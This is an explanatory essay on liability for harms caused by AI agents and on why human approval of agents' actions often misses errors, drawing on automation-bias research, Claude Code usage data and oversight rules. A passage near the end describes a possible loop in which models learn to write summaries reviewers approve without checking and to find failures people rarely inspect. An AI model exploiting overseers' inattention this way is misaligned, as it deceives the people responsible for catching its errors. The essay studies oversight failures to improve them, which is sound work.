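| Goal-directedness | Intent | Instructions to cut stock costs |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | A logged warning that the mill could not resell the sheets |
| Safety architecture | The standard of care | No approval step for large cancellations |

The court would then place these findings in a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, to trace how each contributed and divide the culpability among them.

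Evidence about goals helps mainly when the goal itself is bad. In one example, a developer rewards its system for getting around copyright protection, which is good evidence of intent. An instruction to keep stock costs low is almost no evidence of it, because every hotel wants that.

Predictions are more useful, but their value depends on when somebody could have seen them. If the agent's logs had contained similar warnings for six months and the provider had ignored them, a court could fairly conclude that the provider should have known of the risk. A single warning written one second before the agent cancelled the orders gave nobody a chance to react. Mukherjee and Chang go further and suggest that a developer should not be able to claim ignorance of risks that appear in its training data. That data covers much of the internet, so almost every risk would then be foreseeable, and the foreseeability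 requirement would exclude hardly anything. They accept that courts still have to work out the limits.

Companies may also record less if their logs can be used as evidence against them. A law can counter this by presuming that a product is defective if it lacks legally required logging, as EU law does.

The third part is the strongest, but also the least new, because courts already judge product designs this way. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

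B < P × L.

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that requiring a person to approve large cancellations would have cost the hotel company $3,000 a year in staff time and would have prevented this $200,000 loss. If the yearly probability of such a mistake was 2%, the expected loss was 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000, which is more than the precaution cost, so the company was careless. If the probability was 1%, the expected loss was $2,000, which is less than the precaution cost, so the company was not careless.

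The company may well have been unable to tell these apart. Even after 3,000 clean tests, the error rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. If the agent decides 20 times a year whether to cancel a large order, the chance of a mistake in a year could then be as high as about 2%. The formula shows what the two sides should argue about, but it does not supply the number.

The graph has a similar limitation. It can show that the tool provider, the agent provider and the hotel company all contributed, but a court needs evidence to decide how much each contribution mattered, and failure attribution works worst at this step. Operational Agency is best seen as a useful list of documents to request in a lawsuit. It would not help the mill with its main difficulty in negligence, which is that the mill lost only money. Mukherjee and Chang's "accountability chasm" fits some cases much better than others,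 and it hardly applies to the mill's contract claim, which needs no evidence of anyone's state of mind.

### Strict liability or fault?

The European Union defends strict liability, meaning liability without fault, as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly. The argument is stronger for agents than for most products, because fault is hard to prove when the evidence is technical and the defendant owns it. Strict liability also covers the cases that worried Matthias, in which everyone took reasonable care and someone was still harmed.

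Economists add that a fault rule gives a company no reason to ask whether it should use an agent at all. Say an agent saves a company $50,000 a year but causes outsiders $60,000 of harm a year, even with every reasonable precaution. Under a fault rule, the company pays nothing because it was not careless, so it keeps the agent running even though society loses $10,000 a year. Under strict liability, it would pay the $60,000 and switch the agent off. If the harm were only $40,000, the company would keep the agent under either rule, but only strict liability would compensate the victims.

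Supporters of a fault rule reply that this works only if the company that pays can prevent the harm. Making a tool provider pay for every bad decision an agent bases on its data would discourage people from offering tools, without making agents any better. Strict liability could also burden small companies, especially if insurers refuse to cover them, and it may give victims less reason to protect themselves. The EU's directive partly deals with the last point by letting courts reduce compensation when the victim was also at fault.

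In practice the two rules are closer than their names suggest. A claimant under the directive has to prove a defect, and a court deciding what safety people may expect from an agent will consider much the same evidence as one deciding what a careful provider would have done. The defence for undiscoverable defects brings back another part of the fault inquiry. Much of the benefit to victims comes from the rules on disclosure and presumptions, which lawmakers could also attach to a fault rule, as the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have done.

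Strict liability is easiest to justify when the person harmed, like the patient, never chose the agent, could not inspect it and had no chance to negotiate. The mill, by contrast, can write a cancellation fee into its next contract, and can already claim against the hotel company without proving fault.

The EU places strict liability on manufacturers, though the deployer decides what the agent is allowed to do. In the insulin case, the patient can hold the agent's provider liable without proving carelessness. The clinic let the agent cancel medicine without asking anyone, but it would normally have to pay only if she proved the clinic was at fault, unless it had built or substantially modified the agent. A deployer's main legal reasons to limit an agent's permissions are therefore still ordinary negligence law and its contractual promises.

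## Why do people trust reliable systems too much?

A deployer can ask a person to check an agent's work instead of limiting what the agent can do, like the clerk who approves the shop's larger refunds. She will probably read the first fifty cases carefully but barely look at the two-thousandth. Psychologists studied this change in people who supervise machines, especially pilots, decades before AI agents existed.

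Researchers use two overlapping terms, automation bias and complacency, to describe excessive trust in automation. People are complacent when they monitor an automated system less because they expect it to work, as when a clerk no longer looks at the agent's log. If she opens a case, reads the recommendation and approves it without looking at the order, she shows automation bias.

Either habit can lead to an error of omission, in which she misses a problem, such as a fraudulent claim, because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, she follows the system when it is wrong. For example, the agent proposes to mark an honest customer as a fraudster, and she confirms it although the order history on her screen shows nothing unusual.

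### Steady automation in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

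After about 20 minutes, participants with the steady routine were much worse at noticing its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They could evidently monitor it, but did so less when they also had to fly an aircraft.

The main comparison grouped routines whose reliability stayed high with routines whose reliability stayed low, so it is better evidence about the effect of constant reliability than about the effect of high reliability. Other researchers varied the level of reliability. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who did the whole task by hand.

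Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested automation with a reliability closer to that of real equipment. Their participants also flew by hand while monitoring several displays, and in part of the research the automation failed only once in three sessions. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Monitoring also got worse with experience and was worst when the display was complicated.

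Such experiments are hard to do well because more reliable systems produce fewer failures to count. If a participant meets one failure in three sessions, whether they catch it gives only a rough idea of how well they were watching. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, found that people who reported more trust monitored less well, but it is hard to tell which caused the other, because someone who misses a system's failures also has more reason to trust it.

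### Missing problems and following bad advice

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on her research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that tested whether people would have missed the same events without automation. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

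Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently have a fairly low opinion of a system and still fail to check it. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But Skitka asked them afterwards, so some may have been explaining their own mistakes.

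The students still did better overall with the aid, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 without it. Skitka's averages imply that with the aid they got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer right on the 12 where it failed. If each mistake on those 12 had done more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. A shop should therefore find out how much harm an agent's rare failures do before relying on a better average.

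### Do two people do better?

A second person should catch some of the errors that the first one misses. If two clerks each miss 40% of an agent's errors independently, both will miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Skitka tested whether a second person helps on the same kind of simulated flight, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped monitor the displays and solved multiplication problems.

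Skitka found no significant difference between individuals and pairs. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If each student missed 40% of events and the two watched independently, a pair would miss only 16%. A drop that large would probably have shown up with this many crews, so the two students in a pair were probably not watching independently.

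One likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The multiplication problems may also have distracted the second student. A parallel NASA study found the same errors in two-person crews of pilots, but did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

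If the shop requires two signatures on a large refund, the second clerk may rely on the first, and both may rely on the agent. The log would then contain two approvals even though no one had opened the order.

### People miss rare things even without a machine

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures without advice from an automated system. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

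Even rarer targets may be much harder to find. In an airport-screening game, players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players had also had less practice recognising the rarest items, which may partly explain the difference.

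Researchers have proposed several explanations. People who rarely find a target become more likely to answer that nothing is there. Eye-tracking experiments show that they often never look directly at the rare target, and are more likely to dismiss it when they do. Some answer too quickly and, if they have a chance to correct the mistake, notice it a moment later.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggest that people often miss rare targets because they are thinking about something else. They analysed data from 60 people who searched online for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the software asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets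 were rare. The result surprised Dewis and colleagues, and it relies on people's own reports of whether their minds had wandered. The 10% target rate is also far higher than the error rate of a good agent.

Rarity may also explain part of Skitka's result. Both groups had the same 100 events, but the students without the aid had to notice all of them unprompted, while those with the aid had to notice only the six it failed to announce. Skitka concludes that the misses come from the automated setting, which is fair because the aid made unprompted detection rare. But the students may have missed those events without trusting the aid very much.

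*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a series of experiments in which having two people search together did not help them find more of the rare targets either.

### An explanation based on attention

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both result largely from how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the automated one because it seems to need the least. If nothing goes wrong, or the person doesn't notice a problem, this seems to have been safe, so they check even less next time.

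This account easily explains omissions, because a clerk who is answering emails does not see the bad refund. Commissions are harder to explain, because some people look at the information that contradicts the system and still follow its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that people can look at something without taking it in. For example, the clerk's eyes may pass over the correct delivery date on her screen after she has accepted that the refund is valid.

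They also concluded that the problem affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice does not remove it. Later evidence broadly supports this, but it is unclear whether experience helps. Wrong advice from a decision aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate in reading mammograms, and the less experienced were more likely to follow it. However, Mosier and her colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omissions.

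Researchers also disagree about how much having several tasks matters. Participants in the 1993 experiments monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but healthcare researchers have found automation bias in people with only one task, mostly when checking the advice was complicated. Checking an agent's refund may be similarly complicated if the clerk has to compare the policy, the order and a long exchange with the customer, so relieving her of other duties might not be enough to prevent automation bias.

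Reviews that combine many experiments suggest that the average effect is real but moderate. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research on automation bias in 2012, mainly in healthcare, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%, a much smaller effect than Skitka found. People may also do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below about 70–75%, according to an earlier synthesis of the literature cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*.

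*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people also often underestimate an imperfect system, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and overreact when it makes a mistake. They may therefore check an agent too much if it makes a visible error in its first week, and too little if it makes none in its first year.

None of these classic experiments involved AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same mechanisms apply to people who supervise AI agents. This is plausible but needs direct evidence.

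### When is it reasonable not to check?

A clerk may be right to check an agent less as it improves. Under the definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a person is complacent only if they monitor less than they should and a failure follows. Judging whether someone is complacent therefore requires a standard for how much they should monitor. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out in 2003 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs.

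Learned Hand's formula for carelessness supplies a simple standard once it includes the chance of catching the error. A review is worth doing if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of the review.

Suppose each review takes the clerk three minutes, which costs the shop $2, and catches 80% of errors. If a wrong refund costs $500, a review pays for itself when the error rate is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 500) = 0.5%. The shop then has the same agent pay suppliers, and a payment to the wrong account loses $20,000. The threshold falls to 2 ÷ (0.8 × 20,000) = 0.0125%, or one error in 8,000 payments.

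| | $500 refund | $20,000 supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate above which a $2 review pays for itself | 0.5% | 0.0125% |
| Expected saving per review if the agent errs once in 1,000 actions | $0.40 | $16 |
| Tests without a failure needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below the threshold | About 600 | About 24,000 |

If the agent makes one error in 1,000 actions, the clerk is right to let the $500 refunds through unchecked. A customer will occasionally get $500 by mistake, but that does not make the clerk's decision biased, because checking every refund would cost more than it saved. If she also leaves the supplier payments unchecked, the shop loses an average of $14 on each one, even after saving the $2 cost of checking.

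The danger is that the two decisions feel the same to her, because she is dealing with the same agent, perhaps on the same screen, and has watched it get thousands of refunds right. But she can't tell much from that record about how often it will misread a supplier's bank details. Even if the error rate were the same for both tasks, the 3,000 clean test refunds from the earlier example could justify skipping reviews of refunds but not of supplier payments.

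Some of the 12 AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said they checked important work more closely, and one said they relaxed once the system had done well. But people can still miss errors they care about. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, how often a target appeared affected people more than how much they earned for finding it when the two conflicted.

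The estimated chance of catching an error also has to be realistic. If the clerk's attention has faded and she catches only 10% of wrong supplier payments, a review saves 0.001 × 0.1 × $20,000 = $2, which only just covers its cost. If she caught slightly fewer, then by this formula the reviews would cost more than they save. Ending them would save the cost of her time, but the shop would still need another safeguard against a $20,000 mistake.

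The formula also treats the shop as one decision-maker, but the clerk spends the time and the shop bears the loss. If her manager counts how many cases she clears in an hour, approving them quickly may make sense for her even when the shop would gain from a slower review. After decades of research on complacency, a manager can foresee that someone who rarely finds errors will begin to miss them. The manager therefore shares responsibility for a missed error if the clerk's workload made careful checking impossible.

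### A better agent can let more errors through

In an invented example, a shop gives an agent more work as it improves. At first, the agent handles 100 actions a week with an error rate of 10%, and an alert clerk catches 80% of the errors. A year later, it handles 1,000 actions a week with an error rate of 1%, and the clerk catches only 30% of the errors.

| | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
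| Actions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the clerk catches | 8 | 3 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 7 |
| Errors that get through, per 100 actions | 2 | 0.7 |

More than three times as many errors now reach customers each week, but the error rate per action has fallen by almost two-thirds, so any one customer is safer than before. If the shop had stayed at 100 actions a week, fewer than one error a week would get through. Whether the change is good overall depends on what the extra 900 actions are worth and how much harm the five extra errors do.

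The fall in the catch rate from 80% to 30% is an assumption, and a fairly pessimistic one. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of the tools when tools were as rare as the errors here. If the clerk also missed 30% of the errors, only three would get through, which is still one more than at the start.

In this example, the rate of unnoticed errors per action would have fallen even if the clerk had stopped checking, because the agent's new error rate of 1% is below the original 2% that went unnoticed. A smaller improvement could make things worse. If the agent's error rate had fallen only from 10% to 5% and the clerk's catch rate had dropped to 30%, then 3.5% of actions would have gone wrong unnoticed, compared with 2% before. Halving the error rate in tests therefore does not guarantee that customers will see fewer mistakes.

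The clerk's misses also make the agent look more reliable than it is. The improved version makes ten errors in 1,000 actions, but she finds only three, so its error rate looks like 0.3% instead of 1%. Reviewing a $500 refund is worthwhile if the error rate is above 0.5%. An attentive review would therefore pay for itself, but the shop might conclude from its own figures that it could stop checking.

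## How do people supervise AI agents in practice?

In Skitka's flight simulator, a failure was easy to recognise once someone looked, because a gauge had moved into its red zone. People who supervise AI agents rarely get such a clear sign. An agent's trace may run to many pages, and an invented price in it looks the same as a real one. Agents also take more actions than one person can check. At three minutes each, the improved refund agent's 1,000 weekly actions would take the clerk 50 hours to check.

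A supervisor who reviews an agent's refund decisions could make any one of them herself, but other people use agents for work they could not do unaided, such as writing a program in a language they don't know, and then have to judge the result. The agent also explains what it did, usually in clear and confident prose, so much of the supervisor's evidence comes from the system she is checking.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

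Some of the most detailed usage data come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent for writing software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

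In Anthropic's data, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this to mean that as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

That would be a sensible change, but the figures also fit other explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default setting also matters, because a new user who is asked to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, and so has less need to interrupt it.

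The switch to automatic approval could account for the whole rise, but harder tasks or closer monitoring probably contributed too. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns, and people always interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. With automatic approval in 20% of sessions, they would interrupt 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% of turns. With automatic approval in 40%, they would interrupt 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%. This would match the rise without any change in people's attention, but a twentyfold difference between the two interruption rates seems too large.

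The comparison is also partly between different people, because those who distrusted the agent had probably left or used it less. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had received enough help. Breaking these reasons down by users' experience would show whether experienced users correct the agent more often or just lose patience sooner.

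People were less involved in complex tasks. When other companies' software used Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as involving a person when none was involved. People may check agents least on the tasks with the most steps, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

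### Does a 97% approval rate mean nobody is looking?

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

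The approval rate alone can't show whether that has happened. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful:

| | Requests approved | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who judges every request correctly | 970 | 30 | 0 |
| Reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random | 970 | About 1 | About 29 |

Both approve 97%. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful.

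The 97% rate also leaves out the permission requests that users have told the software not to make. As of June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets it run some commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users did, however, reject 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Some rejections were probably matters of taste, since there are many ways to write a program and rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for another.

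Anthropic also ran an experiment using a request it knew was harmful. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the evaluation was for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

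This is strong evidence that approving commands one at a time can catch very little. Ordinary users may catch more, because the testers were working in a test environment and had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. People would probably be more careful with their own projects. The fall over a session may also be partly because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests.

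Anthropic was studying its own product, and both sets of findings supported a position it was taking. In February it advised against rules that would require people to approve every action. In August it was justifying a new default that replaces most permission requests with an automated check. The February report describes experienced users as active monitors, whereas the August one suggests that many users click through requests by reflex. Both may be true, because watching an agent is different from approving its commands, but outsiders can't examine the usage data to find out.

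### Checking without finding the error

Academic experiments have been much smaller, but they show in more detail how people check. Dissanayake and colleagues, who also interviewed the 12 AI users, gave 36 people who knew Python a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

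Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In one task, a program meant to add up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

| How far participants got | Number of the 71 tasks |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
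| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking. The largest drop came from people who reran an old example or asked the agent to "check" its own code without working out what might be wrong with it. They were also often overconfident. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

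Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they did not fix it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, so a company that measured supervision by counting clicks could praise less careful supervisors.

Long traces also make the relevant detail hard to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants.

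In one task, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

In another study, participants used different summaries to judge an agent's finished answers. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps made sense to them. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. Participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the steps and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two summaries came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

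Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into a new display, with links to the evidence, and compared it with the ordinary trace. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary trace. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers when they used the new display.

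The new display helped people find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But its clearer explanation doesn't seem to have reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted, and it seems to have made them more confident when they accepted one. Their confidence in those cases was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6. The differences in speed and confidence are uncertain because the study had so few participants.

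### Shortcuts in daily work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent work. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was often because the agent was taking unusually long. This is consistent with the interruptions for slowness in Anthropic's data, and suggests that users were not carefully following each step.

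For the review itself, developers relied on four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Accepting code that passes its tests | The tests may miss the defect, as the checks did in the Python experiment |
| Skimming the output and explanations | One wrong detail can be buried among reasonable ones, like the youth price |
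| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar field | The developer may not recognise a mistake |

The shortcuts are often reasonable. One developer said that checking every step was "not scalable" if he wanted to move fast. Another read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while a third let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. These choices roughly match the earlier formula, in which a review should take longer when an error would be more serious.

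Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar field is harder to defend, because people then do the least checking where they are least able to notice a problem. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, though he said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Such a review may catch an obvious mistake, but not one that only an experienced Go programmer would recognise.

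Another developer gave two agents the same task and trusted the result more if they agreed. This helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

These interviews show what developers say they do, but they don't measure how many errors the developers miss. The developers also mostly gave their agents small tasks, so there was little to supervise. People who leave an agent running for hours may have to supervise it differently.

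### Does supervision wear down the skills it needs?

In the problem described so far, people do not use the knowledge they have. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that supervision can also destroy that knowledge.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". She argued that an automated system leaves the difficult cases to a person while taking away the routine work that kept the person in practice. A clerk who has approved an agent's refunds for a year may forget the exceptions to the policy, and a clerk hired after the agent arrived may never learn them. Unlike a tired clerk, who can recover after a break, both would need practice at deciding refunds themselves.

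Some evidence supports parts of this argument. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found it harder to understand code they had not written. One spent a long time on a small change to text size. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said her coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions.

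None of this shows that supervising agents makes people worse at catching the agents' errors. Someone else's code may be hard to read only because it is unfamiliar. People who feel they are getting rusty may be right, but the feeling is not a test of skill. The essay research measured brain activity, not the ability to supervise. The interviews with developers are not independent support either, because Samir Passi is an author of both papers.

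In the Python experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Skill at the underlying work seems to matter a great deal, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If agents do erode that skill, supervision will probably get worse. People with more experience of using agents were neither better nor worse at fixing the defects, but a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

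Mitchell and colleagues also predict a feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves a fluent summary without checking it. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next model on it, so that model learns to produce summaries that people approve quickly. Supervisors then check even less. An agent might also learn which failures people are unlikely to inspect.

This part of the argument is a forecast, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". The loop requires developers to reward approval without separately checking whether the work was right. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. The experiment with paid testers also suggests that approval can be a very poor measure of safety. But evidence for each step does not show that the whole loop is operating, and a developer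 could break it by testing the agent's work independently.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the common objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that because agents take actions, people have to follow a plan while it is already running, instead of only assessing results as they do with a search engine. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up.

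The Python experiment gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had done, and fixed 51% in the tasks that followed. They did extra checking about as often as before, but more of it was relevant. Some of the gain may have come from practice, and one participant said the results made him suspect a trap. Even so, people seem able to improve quickly when they learn what they have missed.

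In ordinary work, people often don't learn that an agent has made a mistake. A shop may never discover a wrong refund, and a silent defect may surface months after someone approved the code. Seeing an agent fail may help people catch silent defects only briefly. Study participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only weak evidence that a single success can restore too much trust.

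### Better monitoring or less of it?

Experienced users may have moved from approving every command to monitoring the agent at important moments, or they may have stopped looking and now step in only when something is obviously broken. Some people probably do each, and the same person may monitor an agent at work but not on a hobby project.

There is fairly strong evidence that people often pay little attention to individual requests, but much weaker evidence that they monitor their agents well instead. The rise in interruptions that Anthropic reported is encouraging, but the developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents, and experience with agents gave no detectable advantage in the Python experiment. More experience may well teach people when an agent is likely to fail, but so far the main evidence that it makes them better supervisors is how often they interrupt.

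The number of times users interrupt an agent isn't enough to show how well they supervise it. Suppose two users each interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns (9%), and 20 of each user's turns contain a harmful action. One user stops 16 of the harmful actions in time (80%), while the other stops two (10%) and mostly interrupts because the agent is slow.

The most useful measurement would be the share of known harmful actions that people stop before any damage is done, tracked in the same people as they gain experience. The tasks would have to stay equally difficult, because otherwise a change in that share could come from the tasks rather than the supervisors. Researchers would also have to count needless interruptions, since a supervisor who stopped the agent at every turn would prevent all the harmful actions but also all the useful work.

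Researchers could adapt Anthropic's experiment with a planted command for this. With users' consent, they could show them a harmless imitation of a dangerous command in their tenth, hundredth and 750th sessions. Users get no request to refuse under automatic approval, so the imitation would have to appear in the agent's activity log, and the researchers would time how long users took to interrupt the agent. If experienced users caught more of these commands than they had as beginners, without many more false alarms, their extra interruptions would look like better monitoring. If they caught fewer, automatic approval would look more like inattention.

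## Can human approval be made to catch errors?

If the people who approve an agent's actions often miss its mistakes, a company can change which actions it asks them about, what it shows them and how it tests their work. Lawmakers and regulators have started to address all three, though mostly in general terms.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The relevant article, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, mentions automation bias by name. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

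- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for instance with a stop button

The deployer also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

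Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still relied on it too much. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where at least two people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Requiring separate checks is sensible, because pairs who worked side by side in Skitka's simulator did no better than individuals.

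The oversight duties do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a shop in the EU would still have to help its staff develop AI literacy, a lighter duty that already applies.

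Singapore's guidance is voluntary but gives more detail on how to review an agent's actions. IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short, state the risk of the action, and consider asking for a written reason when the risk is high. Companies should train reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy. Reviewers should also know the field well enough to judge the work.

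IMDA then wants companies to audit the approvals. They can look for reviewers who rarely overrule the agent, decide very quickly, or make decisions that differ sharply from their colleagues'. These are useful warning signs, but like the approval rates for Claude Code, they do not show how many errors get through.

### Green's objection

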